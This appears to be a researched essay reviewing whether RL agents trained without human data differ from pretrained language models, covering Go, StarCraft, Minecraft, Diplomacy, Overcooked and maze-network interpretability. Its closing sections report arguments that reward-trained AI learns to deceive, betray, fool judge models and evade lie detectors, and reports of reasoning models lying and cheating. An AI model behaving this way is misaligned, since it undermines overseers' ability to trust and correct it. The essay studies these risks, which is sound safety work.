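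AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and human-designed features of the board. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, beat it 89 to 11. Human games were therefore unnecessary for superhuman strength, but these results don't show that they do harm, because the match can't separate their effect from that of the features or of AlphaGo Zero's long training.

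The self-taught program also played differently. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned "ladders" only late in training, although this capturing pattern is one of the first things people are taught. The sequences that both people and the program found probably reflect the game itself, while some that the program dropped may have been human habit.

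*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) repeats the comparison on a 9-by-9 board. An agent trained by reward alone won every game against one that had first imitated experts. But training also penalized the imitating agent for departing from the play it had imitated. The paper acknowledges that without this penalty, and with unlimited training, both agents could end up playing the same way.

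### When random play rarely succeeds

Two Go players who move at random still produce a winner, so learning can begin immediately. Human data matters much more in games where success takes a long and exact series of actions.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded human games before any reinforcement learning. They then measured what each use of human data contributed, in a simplified setup with one map, one match-up and at most 10 billion steps of reinforcement learning:

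| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitated play | 1,400 |
| The same, with added rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

A program that does nothing has a rating of 0 on this scale, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent has 418, so the agent without human data had hardly learned to play. Starting from imitation helped a lot, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points without the penalty. Introducing the penalty added another 380.

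Vinyals and colleagues explain why an agent might need to stay near human play. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often if it starts building aircraft it can't yet use well, so reward pushes it away from a strategy that could help it win later. The penalty for departing from human play keeps such strategies in use long enough for the agent to improve at them. The experiment doesn't show how a from-scratch agent would do with much longer training, or with extra hand-written rewards like those used to train OpenAI Five.

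The Minecraft comparison includes one agent that started from random weights and two that first learned from human data, all trained on the same rewards. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, collected about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers trained a separate network to infer them, using about 2,000 hours of play by contractors. They then trained an agent to imitate the play in the labeled videos.

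The agents then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They earned rewards for 15 kinds of item, from logs to the pickaxe.

| Starting network | Approximate reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks, no reliable supply of logs |
| Trained on all the videos | 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Trained further on videos of the early game | 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

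Gathering one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacks with probability 1/2 at each step has a chance of $(1/2)^{60}$, about one in a billion billion, of doing that in any given 60 steps. The imitating agent had already learned from the videos how to chop trees.

The training conditions weren't quite equal, because the pretrained agents were penalized for departing from their earlier behavior, while the agent with random weights got a bonus for varying its actions. Baker and colleagues also trained the early-game agent without the penalty. It still collected logs and made crafting tables, but it stalled after 100,000 episodes, probably because it had forgotten later skills before it had a chance to use them. So pretraining on human data helped even without the penalty, and the penalty preserved more of that benefit. Each result comes from one training run.

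The failure of the agents trained from random weights also depends on the method and the controls. These agents had to use a mouse and keyboard as people do, at 20 actions per second. DreamerV3, which trains in a learned model of the game, later collected diamonds from scratch.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers suspected the early-game agent did better than the one trained on all the videos because it had a stronger prior for gathering materials and making simple tools. Even a prior from another field can help. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) describes a team that taught GPT-2, a language model previously trained only on text, to imitate recorded Minecraft play. The model learned faster and scored higher than similar networks that started from random weights.

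### How much prior is enough

Recent studies of language models vary the amount of pretraining rather than removing it entirely. In a controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning failed to carry a skill into a new context if pretraining had included almost no examples of that context. The skill carried over reliably when such examples made up more than 1% of the pretraining data.

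*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started reinforcement learning at different points in the pretraining of a model with a billion weights. After only 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) of pretraining, reinforcement learning could raise the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from about 2% to about 18%, but some runs started this early never improved.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why a weak prior can be enough. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 128 attempts is

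$$1-(1-0.02)^{128}\approx 0.92$$

so reward nearly always has a success to reinforce. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the probability falls to about 0.01%.

A strong prior may be necessary when a model gets very little training. Some researchers had reported that a single training example could improve a language model as much as a whole dataset. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that many such surprising results occur only when the pretrained model is already good at the task, while ordinary reinforcement learning also works when the model isn't. This fits the idea that a small amount of training can bring out a behavior the model already has. But these studies measure the trained skill, not effects on unrelated behavior.

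### Taking prior knowledge away from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, takes a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked while keeping its rules and layout the same. Each version had 120 players, who were not told the goal.

| What the new graphics hid | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
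|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object was | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces people could walk on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Those surfaces, and which of them were alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| What each object was, and where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When both were plain colored blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With everything hidden, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The 20-minute average therefore probably understates the difficulty.

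The new graphics might have been harder to process. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. Averaged over successful runs, hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were climbable made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network is built to treat similar patches of an image similarly. So even an agent with random weights can have a useful prior in its architecture.

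People kept a large advantage over the agent even when the graphics meant nothing to them. In another simple game, people needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary graphics and 6,500 with meaningless ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. Even with meaningless graphics, people still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

Prior knowledge can also give people the wrong goal. In a game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, all 30 players assumed they should reach the princess, but reaching her ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' mistake was similar to the maze agent's, but their wrong goal came from experience outside the game.

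### Conventions in Diplomacy

An agent can be strong by itself and still be a poor partner. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They also have to cooperate, because a unit often needs another player's support to win an attack, and the support order must match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to guess each other's plans from their moves.

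Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play from random weights. In a two-player version of the game, where cooperation is useless, DORA scored 78% against top human players after an adjustment for luck. For the seven-player game, the researchers also trained an agent that had first learned from human games. They then compared agents, including SearchBot, an older program based on human data, by having one play against six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%.

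| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| Agent with a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Agent with a human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent with a human start | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA trained with another random seed | 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run was alone |

DORA plays well with copies of itself but badly with other players. Two runs of DORA that differed only in their random seed couldn't work together either, so this doesn't mean that it is especially bad with people. Allies can often coordinate an attack in several equally good ways, and each run seems to settle on a different one. Human data steers an agent toward the ways people use.

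The two training methods differed in more than the starting weights. The agent that started from human data did best when Bakhtin and colleagues kept its move-suggesting network fixed during self-play and stopped training early. This agent also didn't use DORA's method for discovering new moves. Human influence on it therefore continued throughout training.

A later study separated a human start from continuing human influence. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent named Diplodocus to maximize

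$$u(\pi)-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

Here $u(\pi)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$, and $\tau$ is a policy that imitates people. The sum measures how far $\pi$ departs from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this costs. If $u(a)$ is the value of action $a$, with the other players' policies held fixed, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

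Suppose people attack from the north 90% of the time and from the south 10%. If both attacks are equally valuable, the agent keeps the human 90–10 split for any positive $\lambda$. If the southern attack is worth 0.05 more, the agent chooses it about 15% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and about 94% when $\lambda$ is 0.01. A small $\lambda$ therefore lets the agent correct human mistakes while still following human habits when the options are equally valuable.

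Diplodocus models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits. During play it usually uses a very low $\lambda$ for its own policy, so it plans good responses to people more than it copies them.

In games with a mixed group of programs, many of them based on human data, DORA scored 13%. Another agent, which differed mainly in that it learned from human games before self-play, scored 15%. Keeping its move suggestions close to human ones during self-play raised the score to 20%, and two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Learning from human games first made little difference on its own because the agent's play drifted away from human play as self-play continued.

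The researchers then entered four agents in 200 anonymous games with 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the score, and DORA averaged 13%. DORA ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, although the same method had produced superhuman play in the two-player game.

Diplodocus and DORA also searched for moves differently during these games, which could have affected the result. But when Bakhtin and colleagues gave all the agents the same search method and tested them against human-like programs, the agents without continuing human influence still did much worse.

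### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why success in competitive games doesn't carry over to cooperation. A competitive agent that expects its opponent to play perfectly can only gain from the opponent's mistakes, but when a cooperative agent expects perfect play from its partner, a mistake can ruin the plan. In one of their examples, the competitive agent expects 3 points and gets 7, while the cooperative agent expects 8 and gets 1.

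The researchers tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. They trained some agents with copies of themselves and others in a changing population of agents. A third group trained with a network that had learned to imitate people from some of the roughly 16 human games recorded in each kitchen. All the agents learned with PPO, but the third group began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the imitation network.

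Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agents that had practiced with the imitated human did better than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better type in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

Those habits could be rigid. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and stood waiting for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if everyone would move in one direction for a given part of the task, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

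Human data influenced the better agents only through their practice partner. The agents themselves started with random weights and never copied human moves. An agent can therefore learn to work with people from reward alone if its training environment includes humanlike behavior. So the experiment is good evidence about conventions, but not about a pretrained prior.

The imitated partner acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so it might help simply by exposing the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is unlikely, partly because training in a population, which should also provide variety, didn't solve the problem. Still, they suggest that training a single agent on many different kitchens might recover most of the loss.

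Later work gives some support to variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents with partners that follow different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher on average with one of these agents than with an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens, and reports better results with 73 people than earlier methods. Its comparison didn't include the agent Carroll trained with an imitated human, so it doesn't show whether variety can fully replace human data.

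A varied set of training partners may still lack the behavior a person prefers. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), onion soup was the most efficient dish, so all of an agent's training partners made it, each in its own way. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the agent disrupted the plan. The researchers therefore recommend including partners whose preferences lead to lower reward.

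### Whether a small correction spreads further

None of these comparisons tests whether a small correction to a trained agent changes its other habits. The closest evidence comes from Minecraft. According to *GROOT* (2023), after Baker's agent was rewarded for getting diamonds, it could no longer do most tasks that weren't steps toward getting them. But unlike GPT-4o, the agent only lost skills. The Minecraft agent trained from random weights can't serve as a comparison because it never learned other skills.

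A fair test would need two agents that play the same game about equally well, only one of which has learned from human data. Researchers would reward both for changing one habit, train each until that habit had changed by the same amount, and then measure several other habits. Diplomacy would suit this test because researchers have already trained both kinds of agent with the same network design, and the game offers many habits to measure, such as which neighbor a player attacks first.

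Researchers could also vary the strength of the prior within one kind of model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes copies of a language model to make a particular answer more or less likely, then gives each copy the same reward for producing it, to test how the prior affects learning of that answer. Adding questions about unrelated behavior would show whether a stronger prior also makes the training generalize further.

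## Whether agents without pretraining have anything like a persona to select

A prior doesn't have to come from people. An agent trained from scratch on many different tasks could learn many ways of behaving, and later training could then pick one out, as persona selection may have done in GPT-4o. Four tests help show how close an agent comes to this:

- The agent has a repertoire of different ways to behave before the shaping starts.
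- A little training changes which one it shows.
- Traits that the training never touched change along with the trained one.
- The change works through an internal representation that formed earlier.

| | Repertoire beforehand | Changes with little training | Untrained traits shift too | Works through an earlier representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |
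| Agents that work out the task as they play | Yes | Yes, even with fixed weights | Untested | Plausibly, through memory |
| Agents that receive a goal as input | Yes | Yes, by changing the input | Only if the goals are related | The goal input, by design |
| Agents that learn skills without reward | Yes | Sometimes | Possible, but untested | The skill number, by design |
| Maze agents retrained on a new goal | One ranking of objects | Second stage as long as the first | Slightly | Unknown |

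Agents can easily acquire a repertoire of traits without human data. There is much less evidence that these traits are linked such that changing one changes others.

### Agents that work out the task as they play

Meta-learning means training an agent on so many tasks that it learns how to learn a new one. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a network with a memory, giving it its last action and reward along with its current observation. The memory lasted through several attempts at the same level, and training maximized the total reward over all of them, so the agent benefited from exploring first and using what it found later. In small 3D mazes, successful runs took an average of 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. Only the contents of the memory changed between attempts, while the weights stayed the same.

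DeepMind built a much larger version in XLand, a 3D simulation that generates worlds and games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks. With another 100 million steps, 0.05% as many, they learned some hard new tasks that agents starting from random weights couldn't learn at all.

AdA, a 2023 successor, also has to discover hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. With its weights fixed, it tries combinations, remembers the results and often solves a new task within minutes, about as fast as people do.

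These agents clearly have a repertoire of behaviors, and a little experience changes which ones they use. The mechanism also resembles persona selection. An agent that makes perfect use of its memory updates the probability of each kind of task by Bayes' rule, as a language model does for characters in the strict version of persona selection.

This can produce spillover too. Suppose half of the training levels have icy floors, and guards attack in 95% of the icy levels but only 5% of the others. On its first step, the agent slips 80% of the time on ice and 10% of the time elsewhere. One slip raises the probability of ice from 50% to 89% and that of hostile guards from 50% to 85%, so a well-trained agent would start avoiding guards before it met one.

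The experiments on RL² and AdA mainly measured how well the agents did on new tasks, so they don't show whether anything like this happens. Even if it did, the agent's beliefs about the level would change, but it would still pursue the same reward. In a language model, this distinction between beliefs and goals nearly disappears, because the model's guess about who is speaking determines what it writes.

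The change in these agents also disappears when their memory is cleared, whereas Betley's group changed GPT-4o's weights. In a language model, though, prompting and training cause shifts along the same persona vectors. To look for a similar overlap in AdA, researchers could briefly train its weights on one kind of task, then check whether its memory starts out in the state it normally reaches only after discovering that task.

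### Goals and skills on request

A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as part of its input, so its policy has the form $\pi(a\mid s,g)$. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues showed in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) how one network can learn a very large number of goals. When the agent misses its goal, the algorithm also stores the attempt as a success at reaching the place where the agent ended up.

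In one toy task, the agent flips one bit at a time in a row of bits until the row matches a target. It learned to match rows of up to 13 bits without the relabeling and rows of 50 bits with it. A row of 50 bits has about a quadrillion possible targets.

Changing the input switches this agent to another goal. But the bits of the target are independent, so learning that the first is a 1 gives no information about the rest. The traits of human characters tend to go together, so learning one gives information about others. Unrelated goals can't produce this kind of spillover, even if there are a quadrillion of them.

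An agent can also build a repertoire without any task or goal. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues gave the policy a random skill number $z$ in each episode and trained a second network to guess the number from the states $s$ that the agent visited. The policy's only reward, apart from a bonus for varied actions, was

$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where $q$ is the probability the second network gives to the right number and $p$ is the chance of drawing it. With 50 skills, a blind guess has a probability of 2% and earns nothing. If the network is 80% sure of the right number, the policy earns log(0.8/0.02), or about 3.7. It can earn reward only by making its skills look different, and simulated bodies learned to run, jump and flip this way. To adapt the agent to a task, the researchers tried out the skills, kept the one that scored best and trained it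 further.

This is literally selection, but it has been less useful than one might expect. The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (2021) gave agents 2 million steps without reward and then 100,000 steps with reward, on 12 tasks for three simulated bodies. Methods that learn separate skills generally did worse than methods that simply explore, and none solved the whole benchmark.

A skill can combine several traits. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) describes a simulated dog rewarded for standing. It always stood on four legs, but with an added bonus for diversity, it learned several ways to stand on three. Other diversity methods produced odd behaviors such as walking on the head.

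Suppose a developer rewards speed, and the agent's fastest skill happens to be running upside down. The agent would then run upside down although nobody rewarded that posture. This would be a kind of spillover, but the combination would probably vary between training runs, since little besides chance links the posture to speed. By contrast, the language models that Lu's group studied ordered 275 roles in nearly the same way, which suggests that their combinations of traits reflect something in the text they share.

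*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to showing persona selection, because retraining its agents on one color or shape also shifted the value they gave to others. But these agents entered the second stage with only one ranking of objects, rather than several to select from. Ten hidden numbers predict the agents' choices (eight do about as well), but Brown and Young got these numbers by fitting behavior and didn't look for anything corresponding to them inside the networks.

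### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inside of one of the networks that Langosco's group trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. The researchers collected 5,000 new mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge at some square.

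The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes, so it hadn't just learned to go to the corner. A formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the length of the walk, which suggests that the cheese attracts the agent when it is visibly close. In effect, the network had learned two goals, and the layout of the maze helped determine which one it pursued.

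The activations about halfway through the network form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers picked out by eye 11 grids that had high values wherever the cheese was, and replaced the numbers in them with numbers from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the parting square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

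They could also redirect the mouse by hand. Setting a single activation to 5.5 often sent it toward the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues took the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ of the moves along the direct path to a target square and computed their geometric mean:

$$\bar p=\left(p_1p_2\cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one grid gave an average per-step probability of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. At 0.647 for every step, an agent would follow a ten-step path exactly only 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive by a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to target.

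A network trained from scratch can therefore contain a representation of a goal that partly controls its behavior. But the researchers edited the network instead of retraining it, so the experiment doesn't show that new training would act through the same grids. Following Nadaf's experiment on a language model, researchers could test this by blocking the 11 grids, rewarding the agent for going to cheese anywhere in the maze, and seeing whether it learns more slowly.

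### A second network, with keys

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, reports a different arrangement in an agent with several targets in the game *Heist*. In the hardest levels, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, before it can reach a gem.

In a test maze without locks, where the agent could take anything first, it went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time, while subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate the maze with its activations changed.

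The same channels in the network's deeper layers responded to all the objects, including every key, but at different strengths. Their values were strongly negative over the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose toward zero as it collected objects. Raising every value therefore makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. If this explanation is right, the edit makes the agent act as if it were further along in the game, without changing what it values.

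The large shifts also push the network into states it wouldn't normally reach. A cleaner test zeroed the activations over chosen regions, and zero is an ordinary value for them. In every trial, the agent then avoided those regions and went for a target elsewhere. Most of these results come from one network at one point in its training.

The cheese grids and key channels in these two networks only change where the agent goes, whereas the "toxic persona" feature in a language model changes its answers on many subjects at once.

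### Readable features and varied levels

Researchers can find such switches only if they can make sense of what a network computes. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) propose the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of detail if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. The game *CoinRun*, for instance, varies the positions of objects, and in a network trained on it they found interpretable features mainly in the layer that locates objects.

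They trained two networks on each number of levels, and two researchers independently judged how many features in each made sense. The table gives averages:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The two researchers' judgments were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one found 52.5% of the features readable and the other found 8.75%. They could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven."

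The features did affect behavior, however. After the researchers edited the weights to stop a network from detecting buzzsaws, buzzsaws caused it to fail in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. The edit removed only part of the network's ability to detect buzzsaws, since the unedited network failed because of them in 32.2% of levels when they were invisible.

This network's critic also responded to coins. When a yellowish shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the critic's estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network misidentified the shape as a coin. The coin had no discernible effect on the critic in Langosco's *CoinRun* agent. The two agents played slightly different versions of the game, and Hilton's trained for much longer, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

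Later evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. The *Heist* network trained on an unlimited supply of levels, and its first layer had channels that detected particular objects. The deeper layers didn't separate the objects, and neither did sparse autoencoders. A supporter of the hypothesis could have expected this, because the order of the keys never varied in training. But Hilton's group also failed to create readable visual features by varying the game's artwork.

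If the hypothesis is right, readable personas may appear in language models because human text comes from many different speakers. A maze generator varies only the walls and the cheese. An agent trained from scratch might develop features for characters if its training required it to act as many different characters. This idea extrapolates from one game, and none of these studies tested it.

### What "shoggoth-like" means

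Marks and colleagues conclude that because agents such as AlphaZero have no pretraining prior, the agency these agents learn is "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like."

In discussions of language models, the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, stands for an alien network behind a friendly mask. On this view, the Assistant is only a role that the network plays for its own inscrutable reasons and could drop. Marks and colleagues describe a possibility between this view and the view of the network as a neutral simulator, in which a simple "router" picks the persona to show and its choices can serve a goal that no persona has.

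If personas are by definition characters learned from pretraining data, an agent with no such data has no personas. But the word "shoggoth" also suggests that the agent's goals are hidden and hard to understand, and neither has to be true of an agent trained from scratch. AlphaZero doesn't play a role that it could drop, and the goal of winning explains its moves well. The maze network's two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, both come straight from its training. Which one it pursues depends on the maze's layout, so it looks more like a small router without personas than a shoggoth.

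The argument also leaves room for a repertoire that isn't human. Marks and colleagues count chatbots and video game characters among the personas a language model can draw on. A persona is useful for prediction because its traits tend to occur together, and a sufficiently rich game could in principle teach an agent behaviors that do the same. The XLand agents may already have such behaviors, but researchers would have to test for them.

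### Imitation and mildness

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible future AI that learns as brains do, thinks the lack of human data matters a great deal. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that an AI has only two practical ways to find impressive actions. It can imitate people who take them, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Language models mostly imitate people and pick up human decency as a result. Agents trained by reward instead search for whatever works, so Byrnes expects them to be ruthless unless someone designs them otherwise.

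Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) explains why watching people isn't enough to make an agent behave like them. In pretraining, seeing that the next letter is "a" directly trains the model to output "a". A person who watches Ahmed stand in a queue learns only that queues lead to ice cream, and joins if they want ice cream. The same is true of an agent trained by reward. The agent in Shah's experiment could predict where its partner was, but it followed the partner because it had been rewarded for following. An agent could therefore learn to recognize many kinds of player without learning to behave like any of them.

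Byrnes uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much of a language model's skill comes from imitation. The chance of writing some difficult proof might be $10^{-50}$ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The chance doubles about 164 times in total, and about 156 of those doublings come from pretraining.

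That measures where the skill came from, not where the goals came from. Choosing between two equally likely characters with the same skill takes only one doubling of probability, so a small share of the training could still determine how the skill is used.

The agents covered so far support only part of the argument. They show no sign of decency that training didn't reward, and the self-play agents in *Overcooked* got in people's way. But many of them didn't relentlessly maximize reward either. The *CoinRun* agent, for example, ran past the coin that would have earned it points. Byrnes has in mind much more capable agents that plan with a learned model of the world, and small PPO agents are weak evidence about those.

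Byrnes also thinks reward can produce kindness. In his account, people learn by reinforcement too, and evolution gave them social instincts that make kindness rewarding in itself. But such a reward is hard to write. An agent trained on a simple version can learn "it's bad to get caught lying" instead of "it's bad to lie". This part of his argument fits the earlier evidence well, including the claw that only appeared to grasp the ball.

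### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue that AI should move beyond learning solely from human data and learn through its own interactions. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarizes this position, which they set out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents that learn continuously over a long life, earn rewards grounded in what happens in the world, and aren't limited to reasoning in human terms. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying existing human knowledge doesn't answer how AI "can learn for itself to solve problems."

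AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without human games, which is evidence that agents can acquire skill without human data. Results in Diplomacy give reason for caution about everything other than skill, because an agent trained without human data was superhuman against one opponent but played badly among several people.

Silver and Sutton still give people a role in shaping the reward. For example, a user might ask for help getting fitter, and the system would base a reward on measurements such as heart rate and sleep, then adjust it according to how satisfied the user is. They also expect that people could gradually correct a bad reward before it did serious harm.

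Byrnes replies that an agent told to make people happy would look for any means of doing so, including drugging them. Gradual correction would then be enough only if people noticed the problem in time. It worked in Christiano's *Pong* experiment, where new comparisons during training corrected behavior that the first ones had not. It would work less well with an agent that had learned to look good to its judges.

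In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes called reinforcement learning "kind of a forgotten backwater" and said he expects and fears that it will grow. Investors have since funded it heavily. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes Silver's new company as scaling up reinforcement learning with "no pre-training, no human data." In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Adshead 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). By September it was worth $5 billion and had added six "cofounders" (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

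Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab's aim as building agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us."

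These reports are about plans, people and money, so they add no evidence yet about how such agents generalize. If the companies succeed, researchers will be able to run the four tests on agents with a far wider range of behavior than a maze solver has.

### Whether more reinforcement learning wears personas away

Developers also train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, which could make them more like agents trained from scratch. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes divides a model's possible behavior into kindness that lasts, kindness that ends when betrayal would benefit the model, and everything else, such as incoherent or grumpy answers. Training on human feedback removes much of the incoherence but can't separate the two kinds of kindness. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then selects for success by any means, which favors the kind that ends in betrayal. Byrnes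 bases this last step on general arguments and users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more, not on measurements of what changed inside the models.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to last: post-training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has, and adapting an existing character is simpler than learning a new kind of agency. They compare this adaptation to the way evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

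Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that personas predicted behavior no less well by the end of the year. They also cite a study in which under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. If longer training produces agency without a persona, they think it would most plausibly happen on tasks unlike anything a human character does, such as running equipment in hundreds of factories at once.

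Wang's experiment on o3-mini gives them some support, since reward had much the same broad effect as training on examples. But that was a short extra round of training, and Byrnes worries about very long ones.

One reply to Byrnes is that developers can keep training the character. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a reader gave this a better than 50% chance of keeping models decent, even with a lot of learning from experience. Byrnes answered that character training works only because, in human text, honest behavior usually follows a promise to be honest. If people had always lied after making that promise, the same training would produce a model that lies. The further the weights drift from pretraining, the less developers can rely on this link.

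Using a fixed copy of the model as a judge would avoid the drift, but Byrnes expects that strong training would teach the model to fool the judge and that weak training would eventually be insufficient. Neither of them proposed an experiment, but researchers could test this directly by measuring a model's persona features throughout a long run of reinforcement learning, with character training at regular intervals.

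*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a different problem, which would remain even if personas survived. No text shows how a superintelligent assistant behaves, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate from the characters it knows. The extrapolated character might not want what people would want on reflection.

It may also be hard to tell from behavior whether a persona still determines what a model does. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to have Alice lie or to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. Users would see the same answer in both cases. A detector that looks for lying characters inside the network might catch Alice but could easily miss the switch to Bob.
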